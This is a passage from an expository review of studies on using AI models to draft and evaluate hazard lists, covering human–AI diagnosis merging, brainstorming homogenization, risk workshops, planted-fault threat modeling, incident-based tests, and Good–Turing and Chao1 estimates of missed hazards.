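The largest test of merging separate lists comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made on an online platform with answers from five companies' models to the same 2,133 cases. The merged lists were more accurate than those of individual physicians, individual models, or groups of only physicians or only models.

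Merging helped because physicians and models made different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis out of their answers in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In those cases, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time.

The models dated from 2023 and early 2024. The merging rule favored diagnoses that ranked high on several lists, which makes sense when a case has one or two right answers, but it would need changing for hazards. A hazard that only one person names may be the one the team most needs to know about, so the team should keep every valid entry instead of taking a vote.

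In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians difficult cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote their own answers before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Answers written with only ordinary medical resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who consulted the AI first did significantly better.

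This result is compatible with Siddique's formula. The model scored 87% to 90% on its own, well above the physicians, so starting from its answer carried little risk. Siddique also cites a field experiment on 758 consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI handled badly. A team making a hazard list usually can't tell which situation it is in, because it doesn't know how many hazards the model missed.

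Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the model anchored on the physicians' answers. It was instructed to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but transcripts suggested that it didn't. A team that pastes its own list into a chatbot and asks what is missing may therefore get more of the kinds of hazards it has already listed. Asking for hazards in a separate session, without the team's list, avoids this problem.

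*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to brainstorming. Sixty people thought of arguments for statements about health, such as the claim that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half could use it only after writing at least three ideas of their own.

People who used GPT-4 from the start had ideas that overlapped more in wording with the model's (0.899 compared with 0.648). They also had fewer ideas, 3.9 on average compared with 5.6, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Each person's ideas were about equally varied in both groups.

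Some of the difference in overlap follows from the design, since people can't copy ideas they haven't seen. Writing first is useful for the same reason, as it gives the team some entries that the model could not have influenced. Qin and colleagues did not measure how much different people's ideas resembled each other, which is what matters when several colleagues contribute to one list.

### Help with ideas and help with wording

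Dong and Yakura did measure variety across people. In the human part of their metaphor experiment, 644 native and non-native English writers described experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group had no AI help, another could use five metaphors suggested by GPT-4o, and a third wrote their own metaphors, then received five suggested explanations of why each one fit. The table gives the metaphors' average similarity to the centroid, so lower numbers mean more variety.

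| Help from the AI | Native English writers | Non-native English writers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Suggested explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Suggested metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

The pool narrowed significantly when people were given suggested metaphors, but not when they were given suggested explanations. Taking metaphors and explanations together, though, responses within both AI groups were more alike. Help with explanations made the writing more uniform but left the ideas varied. Teams can therefore expect little loss of breadth from a model that tidies up descriptions of hazards people have already thought of.

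Without AI, non-native writers produced more varied metaphors than native writers. When writers had AI-suggested metaphors, the researchers could no longer detect this difference, although the test of whether AI help had changed the gap was not significant. About 37% of the non-native writers who had AI help chose to work with it in their own language, and these writers' metaphors tended to be the most varied. When listing hazards for a chatbot sold in several countries, local staff could write in their own languages and translate the lists at the end.

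At ordinary settings, the models that simulated these participants varied less than any of the human groups. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% as much variety as people working without AI, which is a reason not to replace real colleagues with simulated ones.

People still have an incentive to ask the model for ideas. When 351 evaluators rated the metaphors without knowing how they were written, AI suggestions raised the average score. The gains in novelty and surprise were largest among weaker metaphors, and the best ones gained little or nothing. A manager who judges each colleague's list separately would therefore reward the people who asked a chatbot first, even as the combined list became narrower.

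How the model helps may matter too. In exploratory results from *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants' ideas became less diverse when the model led the work or made suggestions, but not when it asked questions. For a hazard list, the model could ask "Who is affected when the service closes?" instead of supplying "grief when the service closes."

### Workshops on the companion chatbot

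Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested AI help with identifying hazards. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Six workshops covered a companion chatbot, and four covered a system that monitors patients and allocates kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. Each team listed benefits, risks and ways of reducing the risks, and five raters scored every entry.

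The researchers had designed the assistant in five earlier workshops. At first it posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising." The final version responded only when asked. It could give hints, refine and group entries, and look up real incidents in which AI had caused harm.

| Risks only | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
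|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Plausibility (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Specific to the product (1–3) | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Novelty (1–3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

For the chatbot, the AI teams' risks were significantly more plausible and severe but no more novel. For the kidney system, their risks were significantly better only in being more specific to the product. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when the team knows the subject well enough to build on its suggestions. They report that AI teams listed 48% more entries about the chatbot, but that total includes benefits and mitigations. The AI teams listed 20% more risks.

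The evidence is limited, as it was in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of eleven teams. This evidence comes from only three chatbot teams with the assistant and three without, and the statistical model did not account for differences between teams. One unusually good team could explain much of the gap.

The study also can't show whether the AI teams covered more kinds of hazard. Govers and colleagues argue that a longer list with the same average uniqueness score indicates diversity, but raters scored uniqueness by judging whether each entry was specific to the product. Forty privacy leaks that could happen only in a companion chatbot would all score well, even though they are one kind of hazard.

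How the teams used the assistant is more informative. Fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI. The risks it suggested mostly concerned the model's capabilities, while people more often suggested societal and long-term risks. Teams turned to the assistant when they were stuck or running out of time. One participant said that under time pressure colleagues became "less critical of what the tool said," the combination Siddique worries about. Participants wanted to finish their own ideas before consulting the assistant, and they valued it most for organizing entries.

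Among the teams that assessed the chatbot, members who had AI help felt less anxious afterward than those who did not (1.77 versus 2.47 on a five-point scale). They were also more comfortable using or recommending the chatbot (2.74 versus 1.97). Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, but for a safety team it is a mixed result, because both groups assessed the same chatbot and the more comfortable group had listed more risks.

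### Showing people which ideas are common

A model can also help by showing people its default answers. In *Seeing the Hivemind*, Khan and Wester (2026) built a tool that sends a model the same request 12 times and plots the answers on a map, with the densest area in yellow. A slider then makes the model write answers farther from the yellow area.

The slider works by subtracting a small model's word scores from a larger model's:

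$$z_i' = z_i^{\text{large}} - \lambda\, z_i^{\text{small}}$$

where *z<sub>i</sub>* is the score for word *i* and the slider sets *λ*. Words that both models favor lose the most. The tool also penalizes phrases that keep turning up in the 12 samples and blocks words that the larger model considers very unlikely. Without that block and the other fluency controls, the output was incoherent.

Raising *λ* from 0 to 1.2 on brainstorming requests roughly doubled the answers' average distance from the center of the samples, from 0.162 to 0.329, and lowered their similarity to the request from 0.551 to 0.472. Sixteen people rated the strongly steered answers as more useful and more coherent than ordinary ones. That is a small group, and the distance measure relies on embeddings, so it can count new wording as a new idea.

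Before the researchers explained the map, only four of the 16 people understood that the yellow area marked common answers, and six thought it marked the best ones. On a map of chatbot hazards, someone could easily take a dense cluster of privacy leaks as a sign that privacy matters most. Khan and Wester recommend explicit labels that distinguish "common" from "good."

A safety team can get much of this information without a map by running the same request 12 times and noting beside each hazard how many runs produced it. If a hazard appears in 11 of the 12 runs, a reviewer knows the model will reliably supply it, so people can spend their time elsewhere. The common hazards still belong on the list, because the count doesn't measure severity.

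### Choosing an order for a hazard list

The evidence favors making separate lists of hazards and then looking for gaps. For the companion chatbot, each team member would write down hazards alone before opening any AI tool. A customer support worker might start with users who panic during outages, and a moderator with the conversations that are hardest to read. Someone else would run the model in a session that contains none of these lists.

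The team would then merge everything, record where each entry came from, and remove only true duplicates. After that, it could show the merged list to the model and ask what is missing. Siddique's model suggests that reviewers lose the most by spending their effort on checking entries, so the team should set aside time for everyone to look for new hazards without checking existing entries. Terwiesch and colleagues recommend a similar division of labor for product ideas, in which people define the problems and judge diversity while the model generates ideas quickly.

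Clerical help, such as grouping hazards, also needs some supervision because it can merge a real hazard into another and lose it. Siddique's formula accounts for such mistakes. If the chance of a mistake rises from 3% to 15%, and each mistake affects half of the hazards, the final list's coverage falls from 0.84 to 0.79.

A person with a single afternoon can easily spare twenty minutes to write down hazards before opening the chatbot. Without that time, checking a model's list is probably better than working alone in a rush, provided that whoever receives the list knows how it was made. Siddique points out that a finished analysis can look the same whether people reasoned independently or only edited the model's text. An assessor should therefore ask whether people or the model wrote first, and which entries came from the model.

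Nobody has compared these orders in a study of safety professionals. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had a model propose unsafe control actions for a simple water heater, and two analysts judged its answers. Siddique reports that 64% of the answers contained something useful. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), a case study of emergency braking and electricity demand management, concluded only that experts who interact more with ChatGPT may do better than experts working alone.

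Security research has a similar gap. In pilots for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), participants received ten threats for each scenario, five realistic and five bogus, and had to pick the realistic ones. That task tests whether people can recognize a real threat, but not whether they would notice that one was missing.

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers work in each of the four orders while researchers record how they spend their time, which of their own findings they keep and what they discover on their own. The mammogram experiment suggests that experience would weaken the competence shadow without removing it, but accepting or rejecting a suggested rating is a very different task from thinking of a hazard that nobody has listed.

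## Testing AI-made lists against known hazards and human lists

In published tests, lists written with AI have included between 44% and 93% of the hazards on the testers' reference lists. Zhou and colleagues matched 44% of practitioners' risks to an entry from their simulated stakeholders. The 93% comes from applications with deliberately planted security flaws. These reference lists differ too much for either figure to predict how a new list would do, so a team testing its own list has to choose a reference first. It can use lists written by people, planted faults, or past incidents.

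### People and agents on the same products

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed comparison with people in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*. They looked for systemic risks in four products: a companion chatbot, a talking AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a hypothetical app that would match people seeking assisted dying with providers. Following EU rules, they defined systemic risks as harms that can spread through markets or society.

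Six agents, all copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each worked through a Futures Wheel, the diagram of cascading consequences that Zhou and colleagues' teams drew. Each agent had a one-word attitude toward AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic," and saw its own earlier answers but not the others'. Each agent listed the product's immediate consequences, then the consequences of those, and then the effects on society. The agents sorted their results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers repeated the procedure 30 times per product. An average run produced 86 to 110 consequences, depending on the product, and sorting and removing duplicates left 27 to 47 distinct risks.

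The 84 people in the study, half experts and half laypeople, each filled in the same kind of diagram alone. Forty-eight of them had no AI help. In that group, the experts together listed 7 to 17 distinct risks per product, and the laypeople 14 to 20. The other 36 could ask an AI for suggestions, and their combined lists had 13 to 33 risks, much closer to the agents' output.

A panel of 170 experts then rated the risks from the agents, and a second panel of 120 rated those from the people. Neither panel knew where the risks came from. Raters judged how likely and how severe each risk was and whether it was systemic. They also scored ten statements on a five-point scale, covering how well the risk fit the product, how new it was, how easy it was to work with and how much it would help a policymaker. To measure diversity, the researchers had a model sort every risk into one of six categories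 (political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal) and calculated how evenly the risks were spread.

The experts judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic. The share was usually below half for the people's lists, and 12% for one group. Some of this gap may come from phrasing. The agents' template required each final answer to name a systemic consequence and the "significant impact" it would lead to, so even a remote harm sounded society-wide. One entry for the companion chatbot links multiplying cyber threats to "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce."

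The risks people listed scored lower on novelty than the AI-generated ones, but the raters considered them more likely and more severe. A safety team may care more about likelihood and severity, since they determine how much harm a missed hazard would do.

Whether the agents' lists were more diverse than people's depended on the product. Converting the diversity scores to an effective number of categories gives about 3.6 of six for the agents' griefbot list, compared with 1.4 for experts and 1.5 for laypeople working without AI. For the toy, the agents' list scored 2.1, between the experts' 1.8 and the laypeople's 2.4. Fröhling and colleagues do not chart people's lists for the companion chatbot in this comparison.

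### What the agents left out

The main results compare ratings and topics but do not count how many of the people's risks the agents also listed. The closest thing to a recall figure comes from interviews with seven leaders in relevant fields. They read the agents' 85 risks for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app, then named 19 that were missing.

| Product | Agents' risks | Added by leaders | Agents' share of the combined list |
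|---|---|---|---|
| AI toy | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| Griefbot | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| Assisted-dying app | 26 | 7 | 79% |

These shares are probably too high. Only two or three leaders looked at each product, and they read the agents' list before thinking about gaps. Siddique expects that order to make missing hazards hardest to notice. The leaders also accepted only about three-quarters of the agents' risks as systemic. Excluding the rejected risks lowers the agents' overall share from 82% to about 77%.

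Several of the additions were serious and specific. A child might tell the toy about abuse without the information ever reaching a school or the police. Children might grieve when a company discontinues a toy they are attached to. For the assisted-dying app, leaders raised the risks of a grey market in drugs and of local governments pressing vulnerable people to use the service.

A looser matching rule would raise the agents' share for the toy. Their list had an entry on widespread psychological crises linked to "AI withdrawal," which a generous reviewer could count as a match for grief over a discontinued toy.

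The agents produced few technical risks and no environmental ones, so a leader had to bring up electronic waste from discarded toys. Fröhling and colleagues also tried Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 for the writing step, and those models' answers included almost no environmental effects either. The three models may share this gap, but they also had the same prompt, which may have steered them away from the subject.

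Repeating the procedure did little to broaden coverage. The number of distinct risks leveled off after about 20 runs, and the mix of topics hardly changed from run to run, with an average similarity above 0.95. Fröhling and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method is stable, but it also means that later runs mostly returned to subjects that earlier ones had covered.

After duplicates are removed, the agents' list for the companion chatbot has 21 representative risks. Five concern worse mental healthcare, four a decline in the population's mental health, and five weaker social ties or skills. The list shares emotional dependence, withdrawal from friends and family, and privacy leaks with the invented list of ten hazards used earlier, but it has nothing specific on replies that encourage self-harm, sexual content reaching children, or fraud against lonely users. The agents were asked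 for systemic risks, which by definition exclude harm to one user, but a team that used these 21 risks as its whole hazard list would miss the two most severe hazards.

### People's lists are narrow too

A model can score well against a human list simply because it has the same habits as the people who wrote it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) measures those habits in developers and researchers. It compares the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documentation for models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 real incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

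| Type of harm | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and toxic content made up 44% of the risks developers mentioned, and technical failures 37%. These two categories accounted for just over half of the incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. But fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and developers rarely mentioned them.

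If each mention counted equally, a model's hazard list that covered every category except malicious use would look 96% complete against the developers' risks, 83% against the researchers' and 78% against the incidents. Engineers who checked a model's list against their own might therefore never notice that the misuse routes were missing.

Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the risks, and it agreed with human labels about 84% of the time. Many of its disagreements involved malicious use, so the five-point gap between researchers and incidents may not mean much. The gap between developers and incidents is too large to explain this way. The shares measure emphasis, and even a category with 4% of the mentions is on the developers' combined list. But entries on that list can be too vague to use. Rao and colleagues cite a video model's card that warns only that the model "outputs realistic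 faces," without describing any misuse this would allow.

The incidents are also a skewed reference. Harms such as rising inequality develop slowly and are hard to trace to one product, so they seldom make the news. Rao and colleagues therefore regard the researchers' attention to such harms as farsighted. Withdrawal from friends after years of using a companion chatbot would probably make the news just as rarely.

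### Planted faults

When faults are deliberately built into a system, testers know exactly what there is to find. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, used two applications that other people had deliberately filled with security flaws for training. AzureGoat, a cloud application, has 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI customer-support feature, has 63.

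The researchers compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, a conventional program that derives threats from a fixed library. They gave both tools a description of each application and diagrams of its architecture and data flows, but not the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that would let an attacker exploit it.

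| Tool | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, some documentation | – | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, more documentation | – | 52 |
| Last two ThreMoLIA results merged | – | 58 |

With its best result on each application, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws (93%), compared with 39 (56%) for Microsoft's conventional tool. Microsoft's tool did well on familiar problems such as session management but missed the ten flaws in the AI customer support, all of which ThreMoLIA's best results included.

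The merged result shows why a team should keep its earlier lists. The two documented versions covered 54 and 52 flaws separately and 58 together. Adding more documentation turned up four new flaws but lost six that the previous version had found, so the longer prompt alone covered fewer flaws.

The 93% score is probably close to a best case. Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen discussions of their flaws in training. The researchers renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but the designs stayed the same. Many of the flaws are standard types that security guides describe at length. The score doesn't penalize irrelevant threats, so a tool could raise it by listing more threats. The researchers also picked the best version of the tool after scoring every version. No human experts did the same task, so the result can't show whether the tool would beat a security team.

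A team could do something similar for a companion chatbot by writing a design document with known faults. The document might describe an imaginary app with no age check, transcripts open to every employee, staff rewards for longer conversations and no plan for closing the service. The team would give the document to a model, ask for hazards and count how many of the faults the answers covered.

A test with planted faults can only include faults that its author already knows about. It suits hazards that come from a specific design choice, but not ones like the gradual loss of a user's friendships, which nobody can plant in a design document. Finding all the planted faults is a minimum requirement, so if a model misses several, the team has a concrete reason not to rely on its list.

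### Records of past incidents

Incidents include harms that no tester had to think of first. *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) used them to test a system that decides whether a named risk applies to a particular use of AI. The system combines the risk and the use into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in in-car voice commands," splits it into smaller claims about parts of the product, and searches the web for evidence on each. If the evidence supports more than half of the smaller claims, the system concludes that the risk applies.

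The researchers had a model rewrite 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database as descriptions of products that hadn't caused any harm yet. LITMUS then had to recognize that the risk behind each real incident applied to the product. No database records risks that don't apply to a product, so the researchers used ChatGPT to write 120 negative examples, each pairing a product with an unrelated risk. They phrased each claim in two ways and also ran an ordinary model, GPT-OSS-120B, on the same pairs.

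| System | Phrasing of the claim | Real risks recognized (of 200) | False alarms (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LITMUS | "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS | "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |

LITMUS scored 0.91 with both phrasings on F1, a measure that combines missed risks and false alarms. Accepting every pair would have scored 0.77. Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that the system isn't sensitive to phrasing, but the phrasing did change the kinds of mistakes it made. The negative phrasing would be worse for a safety team, because LITMUS missed 23 real risks instead of 4, though it raised a third as many false alarms.

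LITMUS did no better than GPT-OSS-120B with the positive phrasing. The main advantage of LITMUS is that a reviewer can check its evidence. When the researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B, only a third had the correct title.

LITMUS tests individual entries, because the name of the risk comes with the incident, whereas someone writing a hazard list has to think of the risk themselves. A team could use LITMUS to look for evidence behind entries it already has, but a good score would give no information about the entries it lacks.

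LITMUS also works less well where the literature is thin. It treats missing evidence as evidence against a risk, so a hazard that nobody has written about fails the check. Tirupathi and colleagues give the example of the risk from several AI systems interacting, which LITMUS often rejected even where it applied. LITMUS can also reject a risk because the evidence it finds is misleading. In one incident, a company shut down a house-buying business after its price predictions proved inaccurate, but LITMUS rejected the risk because it found papers about highly accurate price models.

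Incident records have a similar bias toward hazards that people have lived through. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) judges the realism of generated accident scenarios by their similarity to voluntary reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The paper acknowledges that these reports favor hazards that people noticed and survived, so catastrophes are underrepresented. A list scored this way would gain little from including a disaster that has never happened, even if that disaster accounted for most of the expected harm.

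### Freezing a list and waiting

Using past incidents has another drawback, which is that a model may have read about them in training. A stricter test would score a list only on incidents that happen after a team writes it. No published study seems to have done this for a hazard list, but the procedure is simple:

1. Ask the model for the list with web search turned off, then save the list with its date and the exact prompt.
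2. At the same time, save lists of the same length from a few people and from an older model, for comparison.
3. After a year, collect new incidents involving similar products.
4. Have someone who hasn't seen any of the lists describe each incident as a hazard, and group the incidents that share one.
5. Have a second person match these hazards to the entries, using a rule written in advance.

Suppose the news reports 40 incidents with companion chatbots during the year, involving 12 different hazards. The model's earlier list includes six of these hazards, which account for 34 of the incidents. The list therefore covers 85% of the incidents but only 50% of the hazards. Both figures are useful, but the first can be high just because a few familiar hazards happen often. The second is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 hazards, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to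 75%.

If the team uses the list to prevent the hazards on it, later incidents will mostly involve hazards missing from it, and a useful list will look like a failure. Testing the list against incidents at other companies avoids most of this problem.

Another drawback is that the model will be out of date before the results arrive. A team could avoid the wait by asking an old model for a list and scoring the list against events after the model's training data ended. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) used a related design for opinion surveys in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*. They compared models' answers with security professionals' answers from several years, and included GPT-3.5 because its training data ended in 2021. Testing an old model's hazard list this way would be quick, but the results may not apply to a current model.

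### How many entries are valid

Any coverage figure needs to appear with the share of entries that are valid, because making a list longer can be enough to raise its coverage.

Safety engineers have studied this question for both HAZOP and STPA. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, recommend better prompts, extra training in the relevant field and stronger reasoning to make language models' HAZOP studies more reliable.

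*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports few incorrect or useless answers. A model wrote 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Its input included a nuclear power plant hazard unrelated to the system under study, and the model didn't use that hazard in any of the scenarios.

The model received the losses, the hazards, a diagram of the control structure and several example scenarios, so it only had to complete the last step. That probably explains much of the low error rate, but it also gave the model little chance to add a hazard that the engineers had missed. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, which also used STPA, concluded that ChatGPT may be inadequate without human intervention because of reliability problems, but that a carefully designed process could outperform experts.

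Filtering also raises validity. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) describes an automated system that writes scenarios for testing AI agents and discards the weak ones. Two people reviewed 160 of the remaining scenarios and found problems with 13, most often an unclear role or task, or a scenario that didn't match its risk label. But the system started from named categories of risk, so the review tested how well the scenarios illustrated known risks. A filter that removes unclear scenarios may also remove unfamiliar ones, which are harder to describe.

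Whether a risk is judged valid also depends on the judge. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, three leaders read the same griefbot risks and accepted 53%, 72% and 78% of them as systemic. For the assisted-dying app, one leader accepted 58% and another 92%. The leaders rejected some risks because they were vague or could apply to any AI product, and others because the product was unlikely to cause them. One leader, for example, doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion.

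A team that reports a validity rate should have at least two people judge the same entries, and it should publish each judge's results. It should also list separately the entries that the judges disagree about. These may include the new hazards the team hoped to find, and deleting them would raise the validity rate but lower coverage.

### Misuse routes

Malicious use accounts for more than a fifth of recorded incidents, but very few studies test whether models can list the ways a system could be misused. Adamov and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because an attacker could exploit every planted flaw. But it covers software security, not cases such as someone using a companion chatbot to defraud or manipulate its users.

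Classifying threats is a related but easier task, because the models are given the threats and only have to label them. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave models from five companies six threats to mobile networks and asked which of six standard types of attack each involved. The models tended to make the same mistakes. Almost all labeled eavesdropping as an information leak but missed that an eavesdropper could use the information to impersonate someone or alter data. This suggests that several models listing hazards could name the same first step of a misuse route and all leave out what follows. The sample is tiny, and AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy note that their reference labels are not the only defensible ones.

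*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) repeated the task with eight fairly small open models, some with extra training on security or telecommunications. The specialized models did not consistently do better than the general ones. Larger models usually did better but were still unreliable, and some answers used invented labels or gave explanations that contradicted their labels. A team can't assume that a model sold for security work will write a better list of misuse routes.

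Simulated experts' estimates of misuse risk have also varied less than those of real experts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, studied nine kinds of cyberattack that AI could make easier. People chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, then keeping the combinations that were realistic, historically common, likely to benefit from AI and distinct from each other.

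The study by Murray and colleagues shows what a human selection of scenarios can leave out, though it doesn't test a list made by a model. The grid had four groups of targets, and none of the nine scenarios covers the group that contains transport and emergency services. The selection rules also favor attacks that were common in the past, which makes new misuse routes less likely to be included. The team published the grid and the rules, so readers can see both limits.

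For one of the nine scenarios, an attack on small companies, nine human experts estimated how much AI would help at each stage. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the same estimates while playing five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of each step's chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, and in some cases the humans estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

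Nobody knows the true values, but agreement among five roles played by one model is weak evidence that the low estimates are right. If a team uses simulated experts to set severity weights, low estimates could put misuse routes that depend on many attackers or very large losses near the bottom of the hazard list, even when the model had named them.

Giarimpampa and colleagues found a similar pattern with opinions. They interviewed six professionals who monitor companies' networks for attacks, asking how they use AI, and then had six models answer in their roles. The models' answers varied less than the professionals' and clustered toward the middle of the scale. Six people are a small comparison group, but the researchers also compared the models with larger published surveys. They recommend using simulated experts to try out questionnaires and form hypotheses, but not to replace real experts.

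Existing data would allow a direct test of misuse lists. Rao and colleagues counted about 190 incidents of malicious use in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. A team could group them into types, such as romance fraud or impersonation of a relative, and ask models and people to list the types of misuse they would expect for a given product. The test would need only the type of misuse, victim and harm, so neither the prompts nor the lists would have to explain how anyone carried it out. The team would count refusals separately from omissions, because a model that refuses to answer may be able to identify a type of misuse that a model with an incomplete answer cannot.

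## Estimating the hazards that no list contains

Comparing a hazard list with a reference list can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both. Ecologists face a similar problem because no expedition catches every species of butterfly on an island. They use how often they caught each species to estimate how many they missed. Software inspectors borrowed the idea to estimate how many defects remain in a document. A safety team can use the same method on a hazard list, but homogenization tends to make the estimate of missing hazards too low.

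### The chance that the next entry is new

These methods rely on the rarest items. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains that species certain to appear in a sample give almost no information about the missing ones. Similarly, thirteen privacy leaks in a list of forty entries reveal little about what the model left out, but hazards that appear only once suggest that others nearly appeared.

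The oldest estimator comes from Good (1953), in *The population frequencies of species*, who gave Alan Turing much of the credit. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of hazards that appear exactly once among *n* entries, the chance that the next entry names a new hazard is about

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

The reason is that an entry removed from the list is new to the remaining entries only if its hazard appears once. In the invented list of forty entries, four hazards appear once, so an entry removed at random has a 4/40, or 10%, chance of being new.

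The Good–Turing estimate is a probability, not a count of the missing hazards, so it can be low even when many hazards are missing. In the earlier example of a model that could name 50 hazards, 100 draws leave about 40 unseen. Those 40 are so improbable that the next draw has only a 4.5% chance of naming any of them.

A related formula, by Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new hazards a second batch of the same size would add. It alternately adds and subtracts the number of hazards seen once, twice, three times and so on:

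$$\hat{U} = f_1 - f_2 + f_3 - f_4 + \dots$$

For the chatbot list, this gives 4 − 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 2. A team that asked the same model for forty more entries could expect about two new hazards, and can use that estimate to decide whether the extra reading is worthwhile. The formula becomes unreliable when the second batch is larger than the first.

All these estimates are fragile when the sample is small. In an example from *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026), a model was asked 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It named six countries, three of them only once. Good–Turing therefore estimates a 20% probability (3/15) for answers not yet seen, close to the 21% that the researchers assumed. But one more or one fewer country named once would have changed the estimate to 27% or 13%.

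### How many hazards the model could name

Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates a total. Suppose that every hazard appears *λ* times on average and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The number of hazards seen once, divided by the number never seen, is then about *λ*. The number seen twice, divided by the number seen once, is about *λ*/2. Combining the two ratios gives the number never seen, *f*<sub>0</sub>, and an estimate of the total:

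$$f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}, \qquad \hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

The chatbot list has ten hazards, of which four were seen once and two were seen twice, so the estimated total is 10 + 4²/(2 × 2) = 14 hazards. The reference list has 25, and the reviewer found two real hazards that weren't on it.

Chao1 gives a low estimate because hazards are not equally likely to appear. A very improbable hazard adds almost 1 to the expected number never seen, but very little to the number seen once and even less to the number seen twice. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that, for expected counts, the formula never exceeds the true number unseen, and equals it only if all hazards have the same *λ*. *The Rest is Silence (2025)*, which applies Chao1 to music, notes that any estimate of coverage is therefore an upper limit. The chatbot list covers *at most* about 71% of the hazards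 that this model could name in response to this prompt.

In the oil example, Vipulanandan and colleagues assumed that 21 possible answers were still unseen, whereas Chao's formula gives 2.25. In *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) tested many estimators on simulated populations of 10,000 species. Simple estimators that rely on rare species tended to underestimate the total when the population was uneven and the sample contained only 1% to 5% of it. Parikh's one-word tests showed that models' answers are also very uneven.

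The estimates also depend on how the team prepares the list:

- If it deletes duplicates first, every hazard appears once. Good–Turing then gives 100%, and a version of Chao1 for lists with no pairs gives 55 hazards.
- If software merges grief into emotional dependence, the estimate falls from 14 to about 11.
- Invalid entries usually appear once, so they raise the estimate. Biologists have the same trouble with sequencing errors, which look like rare species.
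- Within one long list, a model may avoid repeating itself, which adds to the hazards seen once. Separate sessions come closer to the independent draws that the formulas assume.

### Two lists and their overlap

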